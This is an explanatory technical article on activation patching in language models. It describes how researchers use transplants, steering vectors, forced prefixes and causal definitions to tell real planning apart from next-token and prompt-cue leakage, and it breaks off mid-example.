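# Control conditions for telling planning from next-token leakage in activation patching

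## Activation patching and how it is used to look for planning

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network computes its output. A researcher records an internal state of the network while it processes one text, writes that state into the same network while it processes another text, and observes how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how particular internal computations produce a network's behaviour. Much of the early work that used it on language models examined factual recall, for instance which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

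Researchers have since used activation patching to test whether language models plan. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, yet it can end a couplet with a rhyme or keep a paragraph on topic, and it may or may not have represented that rhyme or topic in advance. Suppose a researcher copies a state from a run that is about to write a line ending in "night" into a second run, and the second run also ends its line in "night". The copied state could have contained a plan, or it may have held only the next word or some words of the prompt, from which the second run generated the rest. Telling these cases apart requires control conditions, which are comparison runs in which one explanation could operate and the other could not.

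### How a language model produces text

The models in question are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single-token predictions. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the upright bar read as "given", that comes to:

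$$P(abc)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid ab)$$

The model produces one token per run and has no separate store for the rest of the sentence. If it represents later words in advance, it must do so in its internal states.

Those states form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. A token enters at the bottom of its column as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is roughly

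$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \text{feed-forward}$$

The attention term brings in information from this position and earlier ones, while the feed-forward term uses only this position. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "Activation" can mean any internal value of the network, but in planning experiments it usually means the residual-stream vector at one layer and position.

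In attention, a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. As *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains, the model computes a key and a value for each token at every layer. The key works like an index entry for the information at that position, and the value holds the information itself. At a later position, the model computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and adds the corresponding values to that position's residual stream in proportion to the match. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 attention links from earlier positions feeding the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B. Keys and values are linear functions of the activation ($k = W_K x$ and $v = W_V x$; *InfoFlow KV*, 2026), so changing an activation also changes the information available to later tokens from that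 position.

An activation can affect later text in two ways. It can pass through the remaining layers at its own position and change the next token, which then influences everything after it. It can also change the keys and values stored at that position, which later positions can attend to for as long as the model keeps generating.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) showed that an edit at one position can change a later token through the stored keys and values alone. They asked Qwen3-4B for an integer from 1 to 30, changed the activity of one neuron at the last position before the answer, and removed the edit before the model processed anything further. The model wrote "1" as the first digit with or without the edit, but the edit changed the full answer from 17 to 15. Because the text before the second digit was the same in both runs, only the stored keys and values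 could carry the difference. When Huang and Liu swapped the keys and values affected by the edit between the two runs, the answers swapped too. They selected this prompt because the edit changed its answer, and the model was nearly tied between 17 and 15, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

The same route can carry much broader properties of the text. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned a model to always answer in German, then had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values for the prompt. The original model also answered in German. Skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly failed to transfer.

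### The procedure, step by step

Patching needs two prompts, each run through the model. The researcher copies an activation from one run, called the donor, into the other run, called the recipient.

1. Run the model on the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the prediction, "Rome".
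3. Run it on the recipient prompt again. When the computation reaches a chosen layer at the last token of "Colosseum", overwrite the activation there with the one from "Tower" at the same layer. Let everything downstream compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with the "Rome" of step 2.

In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues that used the activation at layer 20, the recipient switched from "Rome" to "Paris".

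The vocabulary for this varies and can mislead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the donor run "clean" and the recipient "corrupted"; some of the planning papers use the same two words the other way round. To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, here $D = \text{score(Paris)} - \text{score(Rome)}$, rescaled against the two unpatched runs:

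$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 that it fully reproduced the donor's preference.

The choice of prompts determines what such a number can measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch tracks only the difference between the two runs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the parts of the model that process which politician is named, but it will miss the parts that represent that the answer should be a country, because those behave the same way in both runs. The direction of the patch also matters, since copying an activation into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, while overwriting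 the activation in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. Planning experiments typically count how often the donor's later text appears in the recipient's output, so they test sufficiency.

### Four kinds of transplant

The word of interest comes immediately in the Eiffel Tower example, but in a planning experiment the target comes at least several tokens later. The target is the word, rhyme or topic that the donor run was going to produce. The researcher lets the patched model continue generating and checks whether it produces the target. Experiments differ in how much of the donor run's activations they copy and where they insert them.

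The smallest patch replaces the activation at one layer and one position. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this with rhyming couplets, patching one layer at a time and sampling twenty completions for each of five prompt pairs. In one pair, the recipient's first line ended "a sudden sense of fright" and the donor's ended "a sudden sense of fear". After they copied the layer-1 activation from "fear" onto "fright", the model wrote the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear".

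Patching one layer leaves a mix of donor and recipient information at the patched position. Below that layer, the position keeps the recipient's keys and values. Above it, the model computes new ones from the donor's vector and whatever attention brings in from the recipient's earlier text. Ma and Rui therefore also replaced all layers at a position at once, so that later tokens could attend only to donor activations there. The two methods gave similar results at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the only model they tested where patching that position had a clear effect. The donor's rhyme appeared in 63 percent of completions with the best single layer patched and in 67 percent with all layers patched.

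Both variants leave the recipient's own prompt in place, so the model can still attend to the other words of the first line, which compete with the transplant. An empty-context transplant removes this competition by putting the activation into a prompt with almost no content. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this with a single vector. In its example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The experimenters move the vector at "in" to the end of a generic phrase such as "Please, tell me something about", then check whether "New", "York" and "City" follow. *Patchscopes* (2024) generalized such transplants by letting the experimenter choose the prompt, position, model and layer for both the source and the recipient, so a vector can be moved to a different layer or even a different model.

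In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from all layers at a paragraph break and inserted them together into a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and a blank line. The model then wrote up to 128 tokens, which they compared with the paragraph from the original run. The new prompt has no topic, so any specific topic in the output, beyond what the model would write from that prompt without patching, must come from the transplanted activations. The setup is unnatural because the model has donor activations at only one position and none of the earlier text, so the method might miss a plan that relies on attending to earlier sentences.

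The last variant adds to the activation and does not replace it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, averaged the activations at the end of many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and scaled the result:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They then added this steering vector to the residual stream at a single token of a new line from the "sick" family. In Gemma 2 9B, the same method applied to other rhymes changed the second line of a couplet from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to one ending "bathed in a golden light". Averaging over 85 lines per rhyme family cancels most of the peculiarities of any single donor, and the recipient keeps the rest of its own activation. But the vector still contains any consistent difference between the two families, whether or not that difference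 is a plan.

Activation patching addresses a weakness of the other common tool, the probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a coming rhyme word, from recorded activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. They conclude that claims about planning need causal evidence. If patching changes the later text, that is causal evidence that the patched activations affect it, but showing that the effect reflects planning requires a further argument.

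### From a successful transplant to a plan

Papers seldom write that argument out in full. It goes like this:

1. The researcher recorded the activation before the donor run had written the target.
2. Transplanting the activation makes the target appear in the recipient.
3. Nothing else in the activation would have made the target appear.
4. Therefore the activation held a plan for the target.

The timing in premise 1 is easy to check from the position of the recorded token, but it establishes less than it seems to. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that "pre-output" means only that the recording came before the response, not that it came before the model had reached some internal commitment. A recording at the token just before the target also comes before it, but there the model is simply computing its next token.

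Experimenters can test Premise 2 by counting how often a transplant produces the donor's answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports transplanting stored keys and values at meaningless filler tokens between pairs of small algebra problems that shared their arithmetic and differed in one value. The recipient's answer changed in about 35 percent of cases but became the donor's answer in only about 6 percent, so most of the changes were damage. Only the 6 percent figure matters for an argument about planning, and it has to exceed the rate at which the donor's answer appears without any transplant.

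Even if both premises hold, the argument for planning is incomplete, as the couplet about fright and fear shows. Ma and Rui recorded the activation at "fear" well before any run wrote "appear", and patching it in did produce "appear". But at layer 1 the model has done hardly any computation on the word, so the natural reading is that the patch changed which word the second line had to rhyme with, and the model found a rhyme when it needed one. Ma and Rui describe models that respond only at this position as conditioning on the rhyme word, and look for planning at the line break. Maar and colleagues interpret similar results differently. They steered at the same word, found that the rhyme changed, and took this to support the view that a representation of the planned rhyme is located there. They reason that without a planning representation at the earlier position, an intervention there would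 not have changed the later outcome in a predictable way. This is premise 3 in conditional form, and the fright/fear patch gives a reason to doubt it.

This doubt applies to activation patching in general, because an activation always holds more than one kind of information. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that even in the Colosseum prompt, the activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement concerns a location. Before a line of verse, the donor's activation may differ from the recipient's in the token the model is about to produce, the prompt words gathered through attention and any plan, and a transplant moves all of these together. When "York" follows "New" in the Madison Square Garden example, the transplant alone doesn't show whether the vector held "York" or whether "New" was enough to produce it.

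So controls have to support premise 3. Repeating the transplant on more prompts strengthens only premise 2. A donor from an unrelated sentence helps a little more, because it shows that the effect depends on which activation the researcher copied, but it doesn't show which part of that activation's content matters. To support premise 3, researchers need donors that keep the suspected rival content (the same next token or the same prompt words) but come from runs where the model was heading for a different target.

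## What counts as planning

Researchers cite a successful transplant as evidence that the activation held a plan, but they disagree on what would make that claim true. Some call it planning whenever they can decode later text from an activation. Others require the activation to cause that text, and a few also require it to affect the words leading up to that text. Ma and Rui applied both a decoding definition and a causal one, and found that most of their models met only the decoding definition at the line break of a couplet.

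### Future text that a researcher can decode

Pochinkov and colleagues use the weakest definition, which they call the Decodability Hypothesis. A model plans at the scale of a paragraph, for example, if a researcher can decode information about the coming paragraph from the activations before the model has written it. This definition makes a vague question testable and leaves open how the model plans. It also suits long texts such as a paragraph about Mayan architecture, which has no single target word and so is hard to fit to a definition built around one. A reliable correlation may also be enough for monitoring a model before it writes, which is one of the uses Pochinkov and colleagues have in mind.

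Using probes to detect planning has two weaknesses. A sufficiently complex probe may decode a plan the model hasn't made, because prompts correlate with the texts that follow them, and failing to decode a plan does not rule one out.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) shows how broadly a definition of this kind can apply. It had models generate series of random samples and measured planning as the share of variance in future tokens that the models' embeddings explained. As the context filled up, that share rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1.0 for a Qwen model, which the paper presents as growing adherence to a plan. But a series also becomes easier to predict as it becomes more regular, whether or not the model represents later samples in advance.

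Ma and Rui tighten the decoding definition, using the term "planning-compatible representation" only where a probe predicts the coming rhyme word much better than it does from other positions. They point out that a line break that attends strongly to the earlier rhyme word will still contain information about the rhyme, even if no later computation uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen describe a case in which upcoming text could be decoded from a model's activations but probably wasn't planned. Repeating an experiment by Dong and colleagues, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last prompt token predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, at all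 layers, with those from a story that had led to a different animal. That other animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time in every model they patched, and usually the animal did not change at all. They add that the words before the animal were generic, as in "a small, curious fox", and could have described many other animals. The result isn't conclusive, because the information that determined the animal may also have been at positions they didn't patch.

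### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model that learns only to predict the next token can still have activations that predict later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is irrelevant to the next token but useful for later ones. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for predicting later ones, so the model does no extra computation for them.

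Pre-caching may seem puzzling, because the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicts the next token there. But later positions attend to earlier ones, so the loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ also depends on the computation at every earlier position $i$. Writing $\theta_i$ for the copy of the weights at work at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

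The single sum improves each position's own prediction. The double sum encourages computation at position $i$ that improves the prediction at a later position $j$. Wu and colleagues train "myopic" models without the double sum, so training does not encourage this pre-caching, and call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

A large gap means that pre-caching helps, but a small gap is harder to interpret. A myopic model ignores the future, so it does better at the present position and worse at later ones. The gap is the difference between these two effects, so it can be small even when both are large. Wu and colleagues' experiments pointed mostly to breadcrumbs in small language models, with pre-caching becoming more important in larger ones.

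*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests whether pre-caching is what lets researchers decode future tokens. It fits a linear map from Gemma 2's activations to the model's predictions up to five tokens ahead, then measures which features the map relies on. Pre-cached features contributed less than features that serve the next token directly, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. However, the test shows only what a linear map can decode, not what causes the model to write the later tokens.

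### Causing the later word and preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen reserve the word "planning" for models that meet two causal conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce it. The word must come at least two tokens ahead, which excludes ordinary next-token prediction.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning that the words before it make it fit.

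They build causation into the definition partly because of the limits of probes, and partly because, if planning is a mechanism, its definition should include claims about mechanism that an intervention can test. The backward condition comes from the ordinary meaning of planning, which is working out which steps lead to a goal. A representation of the later word supplies only the goal.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms differently. They define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of the later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words before it. They consider whether the representation causes the later word, and whether the preceding words make that word more likely, only when defining successful planning. A representation that encoded the coming rhyme without affecting it would therefore count as forward planning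 for Maar and colleagues but not for Hanna and Ameisen. Patching measures effects, so its results are evidence about planning in the causal sense.

Causal definitions are harder to apply because the researcher has to name a target and find an intervention that reaches every place where the model might store it. Otherwise, a negative result is only weak evidence against planning. Licensing is also difficult to measure, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge. Maar and colleagues try to measure it by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then checking whether the model fills in a word with the right rhyme from the remaining text.

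### A two-part test

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the causal idea into a semi-automated test. They contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model settles on the target only when it gets there. Their test uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or latent, ideally stands for one concept. A latent counts as planning for a later token if it passes two checks:

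1. **Future-token encoding.** Project the latent's direction through the unembedding matrix to rank the vocabulary. The later token must be near the top of the ranking, within the top ten in their worked examples.
2. **Precursor influence.** Subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at an earlier position and let the model generate again. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the target must change, and the target must disappear.

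A latent that encodes the target but matters only at the position just before the target counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the target already occurs in the prompt or if subtracting the latent turns the output into nonsense.

In one example from Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B wrote Python code that sorts pairs by their second element, using `key=lambda x: x[1]`. While the model was predicting the comma before that expression, a latent already promoted the "1". When they suppressed the latent, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. Of 60 programming tasks, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

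The sorting example also shows a gap in the test. Once the comma has become a closing bracket, the code has no sort key in which a "1" could occur, so the disappearance of the "1" adds no evidence beyond the change in the next token. Only the ranking then connects the latent with the "1", and that is weak evidence. Nainani and colleagues report latents that passed both checks even though only one of their top ten tokens occurred later and the others looked unrelated to the task. The earliest latent they found for the "1" was in layer 0, at the word "sorted", where the model has computed little beyond the identity of that word. Restoring the comma by hand after the suppression and checking whether the "1" still appears would help distinguish a plan for the "1" from an effect on the comma.

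### Three hard cases

Three simple examples from Hanna and Ameisen separate the definitions. The table gives the likely verdicts.

| Case | Decodable in advance | Forward planning (causal) | Backward planning (causal) | Test of Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 | Yes | No | No | Could pass by accident |
| "Austin", represented at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" | Yes | Yes, if removing it prevents "Austin" | No | No |
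| "accountant", represented before the model writes "an" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as worded |

The number-printing model plans under the decoding definition, however trivial its rule. The causal definitions exclude it because they require the representation to be *of* the later word. An intervention can still change the model's later numbers. Suppose the model works by adding two to the last number it printed. An intervention that makes it write 8 next will also produce 10 and 12 after that. The intervention changes only the next number, and the rest follow from the text, which is the simplest form of next-token leakage. The two-part test could miss this leakage. A latent that promotes small even numbers in general would have 6 near the top of its ranking, and suppressing the latent could change the next number and the ones after it, and so remove the 6.

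In the Texas sentence, the model may look up Austin as soon as it processes "Texas". If removing the representation of Austin stops the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. It isn't backward planning, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. Suppressing the representation should therefore leave "is" unchanged, in which case the lookup fails the test for precursor influence. In Wu and colleagues' terms, an early lookup that doesn't help predict "is" would be pre-caching.

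A transplant could not easily establish even forward planning here, because an activation from "Texas" also carries the word "Texas". A recipient that gets only the word can still retrieve "Austin" when it produces the answer. This is cue leakage, in which the model recomputes the target from prompt content carried over with the activation.

Completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" is different because the right article depends on the noun. The model must settle on "accountant", or at least on some word that starts with a vowel sound, before it writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen treat the choice of article as evidence of backward planning, as do Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen consider two objections. The representation of "accountant" might resemble the output vector for "an" and so raise the score of "an" directly, or the model might treat "an accountant"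 as one long word. They answer the first with interventions that block indirect effects, and the second with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a fixed phrase is much less plausible.

This case also shows that the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs doesn't match the distinction between planning and not planning. The representation of "accountant" helps to choose the next token, so it can be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition, yet this is the only one of the three cases that involves backward planning. Evidence for breadcrumbs therefore counts against the idea that models sacrifice accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones, but not against planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

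The two-part test excludes the "accountant" example only because "accountant" directly follows "an", leaving no token between them that could change. Nainani and colleagues, however, intend their criteria to apply at any distance.

### Separating the evidence: *Before the Choice*

In *Before the Choice*, Sion distinguishes three claims about a model and its possible futures instead of proposing another definition of planning. The model's activations may contain information about later states (prospective content), the model may perform operations that construct or update that information (prospective computation), and the information may help determine what the model does (causal guidance). Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Sion pairs the claims with four experimental contrasts and states what a researcher could conclude from a positive result in each.

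| Contrast | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes a continuation that the model did not choose, and holds the choice and as much else as possible fixed | The signal tracks that alternative |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with decoders that have only the prompt, the chosen action or the candidate answers | Those simpler routes do not explain the signal |
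| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task demands and measures internal changes | The evidence is compatible with a particular mechanism |
| Causal intervention | Perturbs a candidate representation of the future and measures the predicted effects | The representation contributes causally, if the intervention was selective |

The framework's first test concerned unchosen options. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) had reported that models encode correct branches they did not take more strongly than unrelated decoys, by a factor of 7.6 in a short path-finding task and 1.45 in a longer one. Sion accepts that this information exists but notes that the model may have worked out the alternative, it may only have encoded the relations stated in the prompt, or the decoder may have reconstructed the alternative itself.

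Sion's own experiments show how hard it is to exclude the last possibility. Gemma-4-31B was given the rules of a small graph and chose between two branches, A and B, and Sion tested whether a probe could identify a state on the rejected branch. The original target was that branch's final state, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have identified it from the printed rewards alone. Sion switched the target to a state in the middle of the branch and scored the probe on pairs of related graphs, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of pairs, while a baseline using only seven text features and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 percent.

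In exploratory work, a better probe raised the score to 69 percent, but it could have inferred the other state from the chosen one, since only two states existed at the relevant depth. A decoder that did exactly this scored 82 percent. Sion then built pairs of graphs in which the choice and the representations of the candidate answers were identical but the correct answer switched. A decoder using only those inputs must give the same answer for both graphs, so it cannot average more than 50 percent. On these pairs the probe scored 52.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance, although it identified the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6 percent of the time. The probe could therefore detect this general kind of continuation, which makes its failure on the rejected branch somewhat informative, at least for this model and this type of probe.

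Sion did not test prospective computation or causal guidance, so the framework's last two contrasts remain proposals. Patching experiments on planning are causal interventions, and their conclusions depend on the intervention being selective, meaning that it changes the supposed representation of the future without changing other influences on the output. Copying a whole activation does not by itself meet this condition.

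## How a transplanted activation can leak the next token

Whether a transplant is selective depends on how else the copied activation can affect the output. A causal graph of the experiment shows how the donor's next token, its prompt words and any plan could each influence the target, and which of these paths a researcher can block.

### Two routes to the target

An activation transplanted at the last position of the prompt can affect the target by two routes. In the text route, it changes the first generated token, which affects the words that follow and, through them, the target. In the attention route, later positions attend to the keys and values stored at the patched position. This can affect the target directly, or it can change a word in the middle of the text, which then affects the target like any other word.

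A patch to the output of the last layer can affect later text only through the next token, because that output goes straight to the unembedding matrix. A patch at any lower layer can also affect later positions directly, because further layers take the patched vector as input.

If the patched position is earlier in the prompt, such as the rhyme word of a couplet's first line, the patch can affect the output only through later positions that attend to it. The effect can still pass through the generated text, because the last prompt position can attend to the patched one and predict a different first token.

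### Splitting the effect

Potential-outcome notation, which statisticians use to compare what happens with and without a treatment, makes the distinction exact. Let $T(1)$ equal 1 if the target appears when the recipient gets the transplant and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T(0)$ be the same for the recipient without the transplant. Averaging over prompts and random samples gives

$$\text{total effect}=E[T(1)]-E[T(0)]$$

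Now let $W(1)$ and $W(0)$ be the first $j$ tokens that the model writes with and without the transplant, and count the target only if it comes after them. Write $T(1,w)$ for the outcome when the transplant is in place and the researcher imposes the tokens $w$ as the first $j$, and $T(0,w)$ for the outcome with the same tokens and no transplant. The effect with the first $j$ tokens forced is

$$\text{forced effect}_j(w)=E[T(1,w)]-E[T(0,w)]$$

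The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[T(1,W(1))]-E[T(1,W(0))]}_{\text{through the first } j \text{ tokens}}+\underbrace{E[T(1,W(0))]-E[T(0,W(0))]}_{\text{by every other path}}$$

The unusual term is $T(1,W(0))$, the outcome with the transplant in place but the opening words of the unpatched run. In a drug trial nobody can observe the equivalent, because no patient both takes the drug and shows the intermediate symptoms of not having taken it. With a language model, a researcher can easily observe it by forcing the patched run to use the first $j$ tokens of the unpatched one. The split depends on the order of the steps. A researcher could also measure the tokens' contribution without the transplant, as $E[T(0,W(1))]-E[T(0,W(0))]$, and the result will differ from the one measured with the transplant if the activation and the words reinforce each other.

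Hanna and Ameisen ran essentially this comparison on rhyming couplets, using steering instead of transplanting a whole activation. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another sound. They then removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one the model had written with steering and one without, and had the model finish both. With steering on, Qwen-3 models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either version. Almost none of the effect therefore came through the words, and nearly all of it came through attention.

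The attention route is not in itself a sign of preparation. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the rhyme has little effect on most of the second line. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line, and the rhyme sound enters the second line only then. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but they found no strong evidence of backward planning.

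### Why the donor's first token arrives, and what can follow from it

In their retest of the animal stories, Hanna and Ameisen patched all layers at the last prompt token and noted that this guaranteed the donor's next token. The patch replaces the last layer's output, which alone sets that token's probabilities, so the rest of the recipient's prompt has no influence on them. The recipient writes the same next token as the donor run if the model always picks the most probable token, and draws from the donor's probabilities if it samples.

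A patch at a single lower layer doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining layers add information from the recipient's own context. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) gives an idea of how much they can add. It placed trained vectors in front of logic problems to make models change correct answers, then copied activations from runs without those vectors to see how much of the change disappeared. It left out the final layer, because replacing the activation at the answer position there is "mechanically close to reading out" the other run's scores. A few layers lower, patching the answer position removed 1 percent of the change at layer 53 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B and 5 percent at layer 35 of 40 in Qwen3.6, but 43 percent at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Researchers who patch one layer therefore have to count how often the donor's next token appears after a patch at that layer, because they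 can't infer this from how close the layer is to the output.

A transplant may contribute only the donor's first token and still lead the recipient to write a whole paragraph on the donor's topic. Suppose the donor run was about to begin a paragraph with "Monster". After an empty-context transplant, the recipient writes "Monster", and " trucks" becomes a likely continuation because of the word before it. Engines, tyres and stadium crowds are then likely too.

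In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues found that transplanting activations at a paragraph break carries over much of the next paragraph's context, and presented this as insight into the model's capacity to plan ahead. In a follow-up, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the activations at the break between the paragraphs and built hybrids with the lower layers from one run and the upper layers from the other. As they moved the boundary between the two upwards, the output's similarity to each topic hardly changed over the first 25 of 42 layers. It shifted by 0.15 to 0.25 between layers 25 and 35, and jumped by about another 0.1 at the final layer. They attribute that last jump to the first generated token rather than to planning.

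The design separates the two routes better than the paper's discussion suggests. The experiment replaced the entire residual stream at each layer, so the final layer alone set the probabilities of the first token. All hybrids with the same final layer therefore had the same first-token probabilities, and the shift between layers 25 and 35 must have come through attention. It is still unclear what information attention carried. The prompt had named the topic, so the activation at the paragraph break could just as easily have held the words "monster trucks" as a plan for the paragraph. The result also comes from a single pair of topics.

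In other tests, Pochinkov and colleagues told the model not to name either topic, because the first token of a paragraph typically named its topic. This reduces the leak but may not stop it, since an opening word such as "Massive" can still suggest trucks.

### Forcing the first tokens

A more direct remedy is a forced prefix. The researcher imposes the same opening, such as "The", on the run with the transplant and on every comparison run, then lets the model continue from there. The donor's next token can then no longer affect the result by being written first. Forcing the opening is legitimate because the model computes the same activations for "The" whether it sampled the word or the researcher typed it.

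Ma and Rui's prompts included such a prefix. After the line break, they continued with a few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which were the same for donor and recipient. The effect they found at the line break in Gemma-3-27B therefore cannot have come from a first word that hinted at the donor's rhyme. Patching at the shared opening words never produced the donor's rhyme in any model.

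However, a forced prefix closes only part of the text route and leaves the attention route open. If the researcher forces "The" in place of "Monster", the upper layers at the patched position still hold a vector that favours "Monster" and compute keys and values from it. When the model processes "The", it can attend to that position and write "monster" one word late. Huang and Liu's experiment with numbers shows that this delay is possible, because stored keys and values alone changed the second digit of an answer.

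The difficulty is that what an activation contains and how it reaches the target are separate matters. Each kind of content can use either route:

| What the activation holds | Through the generated text | Through attention |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's next token | The model writes it first and continues from it | A later position picks it up after the forced words |
| A cue from the donor's prompt | The model works out the target at once and begins accordingly | A later position picks up the cue and works out the target when it is needed |
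| A plan for the target | The model chooses earlier words that prepare for the target (backward planning) | A later position retrieves the planned word when its turn comes |

Forcing tokens removes the effects in the middle column, up to the last forced token, but not those in the right-hand column. Telling the rows apart in that column requires donors that share some of this content and differ in the rest.

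The middle column also shows why a forced prefix can be too strict, since it fixes the words through which backward planning works. In the couplet that Maar and colleagues steered towards "light", the new words "bathed in a golden" make that ending easy. Forcing the original words would remove the new words' contribution and understate the effect of the representation.

There is evidence that such words cause part of the effect. In the fill-in test of Maar and colleagues, all 23 models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, although the rest of the second line was the only clue to it. Hanna and Ameisen found almost no contribution from the words, but their comparison kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could still use it to find a rhyme. The two results are compatible because the words can favour a rhyme when they are the only evidence and matter little when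 the first line is available.

The length of the prefix is therefore a compromise. Forcing one token blocks the simplest leak and leaves most of the line free for backward planning to affect. Forcing everything up to the target isolates the attention route but rules out detecting backward planning. Measuring the forced effect for several values of $j$ is more informative than choosing one, but a drop as $j$ grows is still ambiguous, because the extra forced words may have carried either a leak or preparation for the target.

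The wording of the prefix also matters, because a prefix that doesn't fit the target can suppress it whatever the activation contains. Hanna and Ameisen tested this without transplanting activations. They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", followed by the right or wrong article. Models above 4 billion parameters named the intended noun more than 80 percent of the time after the right article, but the best models did so 30 to 40 percent of the time after the wrong one. In a similar counting task, the two largest models tended to answer "1" if the sentence already contained "is". A low forced effect after an awkward prefix is therefore weak evidence against planning, and prefixes that fit many endings, such as "and hoped that", are safer.

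### Forcing tokens versus selecting runs

A researcher might let the model write freely and keep only the runs that happen to begin with the same token, instead of forcing a prefix. For a single prompt, the two methods are equivalent, because among samples that begin with "The", the rest of the text has the same probabilities as if the researcher had forced "The". Pooling many prompts breaks this equivalence, because the transplant affects which prompts remain after the selection.

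Suppose the target is any mention of trucks, and half of 100 recipient prompts are about farm machinery and half about cooking. The machinery prompts lead to trucks in 40 percent of runs and the cooking prompts never do. Suppose also that the transplant has no effect on any of this. Without it, every run begins with "The" and the target appears in 20 of 100 runs. With it, the machinery runs still begin with "The", but the foreign activation disrupts 40 of the 50 cooking runs, which begin with something else. Selection keeps 50 machinery runs and 10 cooking runs, and the target appears in 20 of those 60:

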